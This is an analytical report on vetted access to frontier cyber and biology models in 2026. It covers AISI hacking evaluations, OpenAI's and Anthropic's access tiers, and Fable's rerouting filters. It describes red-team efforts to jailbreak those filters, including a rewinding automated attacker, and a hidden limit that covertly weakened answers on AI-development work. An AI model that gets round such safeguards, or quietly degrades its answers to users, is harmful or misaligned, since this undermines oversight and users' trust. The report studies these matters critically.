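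Companies were also fixing flaws with publicly available models. Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool that scans business customers' code, and within three weeks customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over twenty times the number of open-source patches on the dashboard in May. The flaws may have been less serious, and Anthropic points out that these companies were fixing their own code. Even so, a weaker model used by people who can change the code seems to remove flaws faster than a stronger one whose reports go to busy volunteers.

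### Independent tests of the model's hacking ability

The restriction mattered more if Mythos could do things that attackers couldn't get from other models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it before deployment. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, called "capture the flag", a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

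The other kind of test is a "range", a simulated network that the model has to attack from beginning to end. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and needs 32 steps to gain full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

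Mythos Preview did not finish "Cooling Tower", a harder range that includes industrial control systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

These networks were easier to attack than many real ones because they had no staff watching for intruders, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. The ability is still serious, because many schools, clinics and small firms have weak defences.

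Two other tests measured a narrower skill. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. At the highest level, the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. Mythos Preview reached that level for 18 of the 41 flaws. The best of the other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, mostly stopped two levels lower.

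The gap was even larger in *ExploitGym* (2026), which also tests whether models can turn known flaws into attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, Opus 4.6 15 times and Opus 4.7 7 times. Anthropic supported the development of both benchmarks and helped to run its own models on ExploitGym, so the benchmarks are less independent than AISI's tests. But small choices in the set-up could not explain a tenfold difference.

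### Finding the same flaws with smaller models

The best-known evidence against the restriction came from AISLE, which has a commercial interest in the answer because it has its own AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how the company gave small, cheap models the software flaws that Anthropic had showcased. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that lets an outsider take complete control of a machine. Fort isolated the faulty function, explained where its input came from, and asked eight models to assess it. All eight found the flaw. The cheapest model cost $0.11 per million tokens, while Glasswing partners would eventually pay at least $25 per million for Mythos.

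The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was harder. One small model worked out the whole problem and another worked out most of it, but a model that had done well on FreeBSD classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

This test leaves out much of the work, because someone who doesn't know where the flaw is has to search the roughly 35,000 files in the core of FreeBSD. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection and adds that the models received hints about what to look for. The test also contained no safe code, so a model that called every function dangerous would have scored eight out of eight.

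After a reader raised this last problem, Fort gave six models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. Only one recognised it as safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. In a search of thousands of files, models like those three would raise so many false alarms that the real flaws would be hard to find. Fort accepts that the experiment did not show that small models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves.

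A follow-up, Fort's *System Over Model*, came closer to a real search. It describes a simple program that passes every file in a project to a cheap model, then has the model check its own findings several times. Given the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, five of six models found the flaw in at least two of three runs. The additional checking removed nearly all the false alarms on the repaired version.

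Fort then ran the program on the entire FreeBSD core for ten hours, without telling it where to look. It flagged hundreds of possible flaws. Several of the 30 to 40 most promising proved real on closer review, including a memory error about 26 years old. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of the other bugs and prepared a fix. The experiments cost less than $100 in total.

This is good evidence that cheap models could find some serious flaws in April 2026 without a pointer to the faulty code, but weaker evidence that they could replace Mythos. Fort had written the program's instructions for memory errors, the type of flaw in the FreeBSD case, and the program reliably caught only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's main system had found. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports a second attempt at replication and notes that the people behind the two attempts did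 not dispute Mythos's overall performance.

The small models also did not build working attacks. The FreeBSD flaw gives an attacker room for only about 304 bytes of data, and Mythos's attack needed more than 1,000, so Mythos delivered it in 15 pieces. When Fort described the problem to the small models, none suggested this, though several suggested other solutions, which Fort did not test.

In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort argues that the ability defenders need was never exclusive to Mythos. He takes this as an argument against the restriction, but if he is right, the restriction also did less harm to the defenders it excluded. Defenders mostly need to find, check and fix flaws, while attackers need a working attack. If cheap models were already good at finding flaws and Mythos was far ahead at exploiting them, then Anthropic was withholding the skill that attackers needed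 most and excluded defenders could most easily do without. This argument is limited, though, because Mythos seems to have found many flaws in Firefox that Opus had missed.

### How soon other models caught up

On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI later put the figure at 3 of 10, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also beat Mythos on some capture-the-flag exercises.

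With only ten attempts, these scores are very rough. A model that finishes 3 times out of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI's shorter exercises don't show which model is better either, because both models solved nearly all of the longest of these exercises.

Mythos and GPT-5.5 were further apart at writing attacks. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) looked at the 21 ExploitBench flaws for which Mythos had produced a complete attack in at least one run. Mythos achieved 91.1% of the possible steps on these flaws, and GPT-5.5 achieved 58.6%. Choosing the flaws by Mythos's successes favours Mythos, but GPT-5.5 had also done worse on the full set. So within about three weeks OpenAI had matched Anthropic at attacking a weak network, but not at turning a browser flaw into an attack.

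| Event | Date in 2026 | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| AISI reports that GPT-5.5 has finished The Last Ones | 30 April | 23 days |
| Anthropic begins selling a Mythos-level model with filters | 9 June | 9 weeks |
| Moonshot releases Kimi K3, which finishes The Last Ones once in ten attempts | 16 July | 14 weeks |
| Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | About 7 months |

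Kimi K3 matters because it is an open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the American government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But it was not yet a full substitute for Mythos. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 22 for Mythos, and did not produce a complete attack for any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. By then, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, the best in 7 of 10 attempts.

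The next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to perform at the level of Mythos 5, on three new ranges with stronger defences. It did so even though Moonshot had cut hacking material from its training data, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Mythos Preview dates from April and Mythos 5 from June, so Kimi K3.1 Pro had probably caught up with Mythos Preview too. But AISI used different ranges this time, so seven months is an estimate of how long that took.

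The maximum delay the restriction could have caused was therefore between three weeks and seven months, depending on the attacker. Three weeks applies to an attacker who could do what they wanted with GPT-5.5. That would not have been easy for everyone, because the public versions of the American closed models kept their safeguards, which the testers had switched off to measure the models' full ability. Seven months applies to an attacker who needed a model without effective safeguards or a company monitoring its use. A criminal who wanted to write browser attacks probably had to wait longer than one who wanted to break into a badly run office network.

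### Unauthorised access in April

The private chat group that Quiroz-Gutierrez described reportedly had access to Mythos from the day it was announced.

Even if the group did nothing harmful with Mythos, the incident counts against the favourable view of the restriction. The organisations with access had many employees and contractors, and the model was only as secure as the least careful of them. A criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service would have been more motivated than a group of enthusiasts and less likely to let anyone find out, so there may have been other unauthorised access that was never reported.

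The unauthorised access did less damage than a theft of the weights would have, because the host could still close the accounts. A few unauthorised users are also much less dangerous than a general release, which would have given access to any petty criminal who could pay.

### Was the dangerous ability already available?

Schneier thinks it is "just not true" that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right, the restriction kept very little from attackers. AISLE's cheap scans, the overlapping discoveries and the speed with which OpenAI reached similar scores on The Last Ones all support this view. The small number of open-source patches supports a related complaint, that defenders made little use of whatever time they had.

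On the favourable reading, the restriction gave defenders months in which attackers had no model as good. The best evidence is the exploit benchmarks and the seven months that passed before an open-weight model reached a similar level. The Firefox case shows that a well-staffed organisation could use the time. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reached a similar conclusion about the firms with early access.

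The sceptics are mostly right about finding flaws but mostly wrong about exploiting them. The restriction probably reduced harm, but by less than the Glasswing totals suggest. Most of the benefit would have gone to users of software whose makers could fix it within weeks. Users of a small open-source program gained little if its maintainer was still working through the reports in November. The delay to attackers may have helped them somewhat, but most of the flaws were still unfixed when other models caught up.

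Nobody can measure this benefit directly, because an attack that did not happen leaves no record. If a hospital had no break-in in May, that might be because criminals lacked Mythos, had no interest in the hospital, or could not get past its old defences. The lack of a disaster in those weeks also fits the view that Mythos was never very dangerous.

Researchers could gather indirect evidence by checking whether attackers later went after the flaws that Glasswing had repaired, on machines whose owners had not installed the patch. Such attacks would show that the flaws were worth attacking, although the attackers might have learned of them from the patch. Researchers could also compare break-ins through the partners' software with break-ins through similar software whose makers had no access to the model. But Anthropic chose its partners because their software was important, and important software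 attracts more attacks anyway.

The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights offers another test. A sharp rise in attacks by unskilled criminals in the months after November would suggest that lack of access had been holding them back. If there is no rise, the danger may have been exaggerated, or the repairs may have worked. Telling these apart would require looking at software that nobody had repaired in the meantime, and the dashboard suggests there is plenty of it.

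## Vetted access at Anthropic and OpenAI: who gets in

In April 2026 Anthropic picked roughly 50 organisations to use Mythos. OpenAI took applications from people who work in computer security, and planned to approve thousands of them. By November the two programmes looked much more alike.

### OpenAI's programme for security professionals

A program's owner and an attacker can use the same words to ask a model for the program's weak points, so a model that refuses everyone also hinders defenders. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) proposed checking who was asking. Users who proved their identity would be refused less often, and a small invited group could get more permissive models.

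On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its generally available GPT-5.4 retrained to refuse less security work. It could also examine compiled software, the form in which most programs reach their users, without the original code. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the first users would be vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI warned that it might limit access for customers whose requests it could not store or who came through another company's platform, because it would see less of what they were doing.

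Organisations apply by describing themselves and their intended use, and the person applying must pass a government ID check. OpenAI's *Ζητήστε πρόσβαση στο Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Greek edition of the application form, sets out the terms. A customer may use the models only for defensive and authorised work by its own staff. Giving a false answer on the form, or failing to report that an answer has changed, is a material breach of contract. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and can take legal action. The customer must also cover third-party claims against OpenAI that result from the customer's misuse, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply.

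Such terms should worry a company with assets and a reputation to lose, but a criminal who got in with a stolen identity would lose little more than an account. OpenAI acknowledges on the form that its checks will not prevent all misuse, and it uses them alongside its other safeguards.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what each level of access allowed in May. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused a request to write a working attack on a published flaw in a common web tool. For a verified user, it wrote the attack and a test server to try it on, but refused to aim the attack at a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack on a live address as well. OpenAI said it had trained this model mainly to be more permissive, not more skilled.

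That changed in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI also trained to be better at finding flaws and writing attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the model completed 95.0% of advanced hacking requests in an internal test, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2.0% for users in Daybreak Blue, the lower of two new tiers. Only the higher tier, Daybreak Red, included GPT-5.6-Cyber.

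In August, OpenAI said both tiers were open to approved individuals and organisations. By November, only organisations could apply for Red, and they needed separate approval for the newest specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI limited that model to a small number of customers because of the harm it could do if misused. Individuals can still apply for Blue if they have a paid plan, pass an ID check and use a physical security key. But OpenAI keeps its standard filters on for Blue users of its newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, so the individual defenders it set out to serve in April now get fewer refusals only on its older models.

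### GPT-Rosalind and the gate around biology

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, two days after GPT-5.4-Cyber. It reviews research papers, analyses genetic and protein data, plans experiments and uses scientific databases. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a test with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics on unpublished RNA sequences. The best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th at designing one.

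Researchers fear that similar skills could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. More than 100 scientists had already called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

OpenAI admitted only organisations, at first business customers in the United States such as Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI's *Request access* lists three requirements:

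- legitimate research with a clear public benefit;
- good governance, including a named person responsible for safety and measures against misuse by insiders;
- security that limits the model to staff with an approved need for it.

A large drug company already has the compliance staff to meet these conditions, while a university laboratory of four people may not. OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide in September. It also created an academic plan, but only for laboratories at American universities, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. A laboratory elsewhere has to apply through an organisation with a business agreement. OpenAI's access also has two tiers, and approval for the everyday one, Discovery, does not include the stronger GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

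Giving defenders early access helps much less with a biology model like Rosalind than with Mythos, because Amgen can't fix weaknesses in the human immune system the way a software company patches its code. If restricting access to Rosalind is a safety measure, the restriction has to last as long as the danger does.

It is also uncertain how much capability the restriction withholds. On LABBench2, a set of 11 kinds of research task, Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on only six, so people without access lost nothing measurable on the other five. But the benchmark measures useful laboratory work, not help with weapons, so it can't show how dangerous a general release would be.

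### Anthropic's move from invitations to applications

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing. It said it had chosen organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them an attack might affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The new members came from industries such as power, water and healthcare. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

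Choosing by the size of the possible disaster is reasonable when there are few places. But Anthropic estimated in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, and it had admitted about 200.

In August, Anthropic let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, without giving them direct access to the model, as its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but can't tell Mythos to write an attack. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because an attacker could also use the list of flaws. Anthropic intends the scans for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code, so the remaining risk depends largely on how well Anthropic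 can enforce that limit.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which takes applications. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), adds that individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier and that all participants must let Anthropic retain their data.

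| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Open to individuals | Blue: malware analysis, incident response and similar defensive work | Defense Access: much the same work |
| Organisations only | Red: authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Red Team Access: authorised test attacks |
| Most selective | GPT-6 Cyber, by separate approval | Specialized Access, which takes in the Glasswing members |
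| Newest models at the lowest level | Standard filters stay on | Fewer filters, including on Mythos |

In April OpenAI had the more open programme. By November an individual researcher could, at least on paper, get more from Anthropic.

The later terms also weigh against the theory that Anthropic restricts Mythos to sell it at a premium. Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic charges the same for Fable 5.2, the version of the model with stronger filters that it sells to everyone.

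### Imitation or a shared danger

In its April post, OpenAI criticised the approach behind Glasswing without naming Anthropic. The company wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and hoped to automate the checks over time.

OpenAI has not kept fully to that principle. Its reviewers now also consider whether an applicant can strengthen the wider security field, which requires them to judge who matters. Automated checks can also be arbitrary. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user of OpenAI's forum complained that they had passed the ID check but were still turned away, and that support staff couldn't say why. The same user had got into Anthropic's programme instantly. One complaint can't show how common this is, but an identity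 check is hardly a clear criterion if support staff can't explain its results.

Some observers suspected that OpenAI was copying Anthropic. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) considers "Anthropic envy" as a motive, but sees both companies developing a more careful way to release dangerous models. The dates support that view, because OpenAI started its programme on 5 February, almost three weeks before Anthropic's own staff began using Mythos. Rivalry may explain why OpenAI expanded the programme one week after Glasswing, but not why it started the programme.

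Even so, GPT-5.4-Cyber is weak evidence that Anthropic was right to withhold Mythos. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that access to unfiltered hacking help should be restricted, but not that access to the whole model should be. It was still selling GPT-5.4 to the public, and it expected versions of its existing safeguards to be good enough for more powerful models. Later that month it put GPT-5.5 on general sale, which soon matched Mythos at attacking a simulated company network.

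OpenAI's behaviour in August is better evidence of danger. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra, its next major model, after Astra reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. A company that only wanted to imitate Anthropic's publicity could have restricted a specialist model with few potential buyers. Delaying a general model puts far more revenue at risk, and OpenAI did it because of its own tests. Both companies still benefit when people think their models are powerful, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a finding from a public body such as AISI. Probably the danger was real and competition affected when each company announced its response.

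### Who is left out

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). They had commercial reasons to want it, since the launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest security vendors, and smaller competitors lacked a tool that both firms had.

Schneier objects on safety grounds that fifty companies cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community. The objection is strong because much important software is obscure. The people who understand the controller in a water pump, or a regional hospital's records system, may work at a university or for themselves. Engineers at a large technology company may never have seen either system, and they can't learn from a model which flaws would matter most in practice. A better choice of recipients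 would partly address Schneier's objection, but not the Stimson Center's worry about concentrated power.

Foreign defenders are in a weaker position than American ones. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a Financial Times list of 14 countries with organisations in the June expansion, all friendly to the United States. The list was incomplete, but it included no countries in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. People there often run the same software as everyone else, so they benefit when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs it, but those repairs don't help when the flaw is in a program that only local firms use. The US government's order in June also showed that foreigners could lose their access overnight.

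The main reply is that every new recipient is another possible leak. If each organisation has a 0.5% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. With several thousand, a leak is practically certain. A company that admits thousands of applicants has to assume that some are hostile, and rely on monitoring and on limits to what each tier can do. This is a good argument for giving most applicants less than full access, though not for denying them access altogether.

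The companies can also point to their help for groups that could not pay. In April, Anthropic donated $2.5 million to two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Open-source maintainers could also apply for access through a separate programme. Anthropic added $35 million in credits for open-source security in August and free scans for open-source projects in October. OpenAI has offered $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups including local governments, community banks, non-profits and maintainers, according to its *Daybreak*.

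Credits can turn recipients into customers, though they help volunteers who would otherwise have nothing. They do not resolve the complaint about power, because the same two companies decide who receives them. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind, but six months later applications for its new tiers still went to Anthropic.

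### The White House's objection

In late April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the plan. Lowenkron and Anderson write in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that an administration official confirmed this to Bloomberg.

David Sacks, who advised the president on AI, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to the Journal's account in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives security as a second reason for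 the opposition.

The National Security Agency was already using Mythos, so the White House may have opposed the plan partly because officials worried that 70 newcomers would slow down the government's own work. Anthropic denied any shortage, and five weeks after the reports it gave about 150 organisations access, twice as many as in the plan. It said it had worked closely with the government and others in the weeks before.

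In this episode, the company wanted to widen access and elected politicians' staff wanted to keep it narrow, so the usual complaint about corporate power doesn't fit. Putting officials in charge would not by itself make the choice of recipients fairer or more open. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that regulating by contract gives the agency that negotiates the contract "a huge amount of power." Tillipman was discussing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but private talks about who may use Mythos have a similar weakness, because a company that the White House wanted to keep out had no published rule to appeal to.

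American officials have since benefited from vetted access. On 30 November, Anthropic announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) that verified security teams in the US public sector could use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud service for government.

### How the wrong recipients defeat a restriction

A developer can restrict a model for sincere reasons and still protect very few people if it gives the model to organisations that don't need it or can't act on what it finds. Early access does the most good when the recipient couldn't have found the flaws another way and can fix them. Large technology companies can easily fix flaws, but they already employ many people to look for them. A hospital may be unable to fix them because it can't rewrite software it bought from someone else. A volunteer maintainer can change the code but may not have time.

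Recipients may also duplicate each other's work. If fifty companies all use the same open-source component, all fifty may find the same flaw in it and send a report to the same volunteer. The companies would then report a large total number of flaws, but the number repaired would depend on how much free time the volunteer has.

Partial repairs can protect people less than the number of repairs suggests. Suppose a hospital's network runs 20 programs with a serious flaw, and organisations with early access repair 15 of them. An attacker needs only one of the remaining five, so the chance of a break-in may have fallen by much less than three quarters.

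In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Finding flaws had become easy, and the work that followed was slowing defenders down. For neglected software, the best recipient of access may therefore be a team that writes the patches for the maintainer. OpenAI does this with the security firm Trail of Bits in a project called Patch the Planet, where the firm's experts check the findings and test patches before a maintainer sees them. OpenAI counts 1,885 findings in 65 open-source projects, with 661 patches written and 458 accepted by maintainers. The accepted patches equal 24% of the findings, compared with the 12% of reported flaws that Anthropic knew maintainers had patched by November. The two companies count differently, and OpenAI's figure covers far fewer projects, but a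 volunteer clearly has less work to do with a finished patch than with another report.

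## Claude Fable 5: public release with restricted answers

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began selling a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. It released the same weights to the partners in Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos 5, without Fable's filters on hacking. When a Fable user asks for help with hacking, biology or chemistry, or seems to be collecting answers to train a copy, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead.

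After restricting who could use its best model in April, Anthropic opened it to far more people in June and instead restricted which questions the model would answer. Because Anthropic no longer knew who its users were, the protection depended on software recognising dangerous requests.

### How the rerouting works

Anthropic's system card for the two models describes two stages of detection for hacking. A simple detector, called a probe, screens all traffic by reading the numbers that Fable computes internally while it handles a request. It passes anything suspicious to a misuse classifier, a separate AI model trained to recognise attacks. The two results together determine whether Fable may answer.

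In Claude's own apps, Opus 4.8 then answers instead, and the user sees a notice saying so. Companies using Fable through the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set Opus to answer automatically.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 known crashes in an old version of Firefox and asked each for a working attack. Mythos 5 produced one in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. On ExploitBench, the test that uses flaws in Chrome, Fable's filters caught 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. If the filters work, Fable gives a criminal almost nothing that Opus 4.8 didn't already offer, so the marginal risk of the release depends on how hard the filters are to bypass.

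Anthropic tested Fable's filters with an automated attacker that could rewind a conversation whenever Fable blocked it. The attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks using Fable, compared with 57% using Opus 4.8 with its usual filters. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts against a version of Opus with filters like Fable's. They completed two individual tasks but found no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks most hacking tasks at once. The competitors could not rewind conversations or fully automate their attempts, though a real attacker might.

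The AI Security Institute did better, getting Fable to answer single questions about hacking within hours. About two days later, it could sometimes get several steps of an attack. When Fable went on sale, the institute had not yet got a complete long attack but was still trying.

Anthropic expected the filters to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", which should be enough to stop most petty criminals. A state agency can keep attacking for longer than that, so Anthropic was relying on monitoring to detect a breach by such an attacker and on its engineers to close it. By November, Anthropic no longer thought its misuse filters were good enough for new models.

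Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus rather than trying to separate the dangerous ones from the harmless ones. It had concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach its policy's threshold for help with inventing new biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear" judgement than with earlier models. It also thought the model could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts. The model's hacking skills also put it in the lower of the two risk tiers in Anthropic's compliance framework. As with Mythos Preview, the company restricted more than its written thresholds required.

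### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic deliberately blocked some harmless requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the filters have a "safety margin", a band of requests that are probably harmless but that Fable refuses anyway. Someone who gets slightly past the filters then gets answers only to requests in this band. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

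Anthropic reported at the launch that the filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate varied widely between users, since a lawyer might never trigger them while a biologist would do so constantly. Programmers were also affected. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests programming and other command-line work, 20.9% of Fable's trials ended with Opus taking over. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 84.3% and Opus 82.7%, so the filters removed about 70% of Mythos's improvement over Opus, the older model. The benchmark may contain more security work than most programmers do, but professional programmers were clearly getting less than the headline scores suggested.

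Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Security workers could apply for fewer restrictions on Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised a similar programme that would give some biologists Fable without the biology filters. Anthropic's page for the current version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, still warns that many security and biology questions go to weaker models, and invites affected teams to apply for adjusted safeguards.

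### Why June

Anthropic released Fable in June because it judged that its safeguards had become strong enough. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also wanted to release the model quickly, so it accepted false alarms for some customers rather than take more time to build filters that made fewer mistakes.

Some people blamed the restriction in April on a shortage of computing capacity. Fable's terms of sale show that Anthropic was still short of capacity in June. Subscribers could use the model at no extra cost only until 22 June, after which they would have to buy credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it in ordinary plans again. Anthropic released Fable anyway and rationed it by price. It could have tried the same in April, so a shortage is less convincing as the whole explanation for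 withholding Mythos Preview. But rationing would have been harder then, because Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much per token.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, pointed out that the release also came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. A company preparing to sell shares has an obvious reason to want its best product to earn money, but the timing can't show that the filing caused the release. Anthropic said in April that it hoped to release such a model once it had strong enough safeguards, and it wrote at the launch that it had been improving them over the previous few months. The shares did not begin trading until November, so a few more weeks of testing in June need not have delayed the sale.

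The AI Security Institute's unfinished test is more informative than the filing date because it shows that Anthropic was willing to launch while a capable outside tester was still making progress against the filters. Anthropic may have hurried because of investors or competition with OpenAI, or it may have sincerely believed that the remaining risk was small. Internal records of when it chose the launch date, and what it had learned from its tests by then, would help to establish the reason.

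### The hidden limit on AI development

Fable had another restriction, which Anthropic mentioned in the 319-page system card but not in its launch announcement. Users would not have known when the restriction applied to them.

The hidden limit applied to "frontier LLM development", meaning work on building the most advanced large language models. The system card gave three examples: systems for the first and largest stage of training, systems that spread training over many computers, and the design of AI chips. The limit affected people who were asking Fable for help with engineering. Distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a copy, was restricted openly. The launch announcement listed it with hacking and biology as subjects on which Fable would tell users that Opus was answering. Some accounts differ from Anthropic's documents. The Stimson Center, for example, writes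 that Anthropic hid the limit on distillation.

In these cases Fable itself would still answer, but less well. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces the original text of the card, which lists ways to weaken the answers, such as altering the user's request before Fable received it or steering the model's internal calculations. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

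Researchers objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected their complaints in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's own work on an AI scientist, feared that the limit would hold back people who build AI for medical research.

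Secrecy made the restriction worse than an open refusal. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the question was too hard, the model had made a mistake, or Anthropic had deliberately weakened it. Anyone the filter caught by mistake would not have known to complain, so Anthropic would have learned less about its errors. Only 3 requests in 10,000 were affected, but nobody working on language models could rule out that theirs were among them.

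Anthropic told journalists on 10 June that it would make the limit visible, and revised the system card the next day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's notice to developers, in which Anthropic confirms that the change concerned "safeguards for frontier LLM development". From that week, Opus 4.8 would answer the affected requests, and users would see every time this happened.

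Anthropic also explained in the notice why it had hidden the limit. People can probe a visible filter by rewording a request until it gets through, so the filter has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden filter can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic called hiding the limit "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

This is a real engineering problem, but it applies equally to hacking and biology, where Anthropic had decided from the start to tell users about the limits. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, thought those visible limits were consistent and within Anthropic's rights. He asked why the company had not built a similar filter for AI research, and concluded that the hidden limit looked more like a way to protect its competitive position. When Anthropic switched to a visible filter, Lambert gave it credit for acting quickly but thought the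 change had not restored the lost trust.

The apology was for the secrecy. Anthropic kept the restriction, although Willison wanted it to drop the whole category.

### Protecting the product and preventing copies

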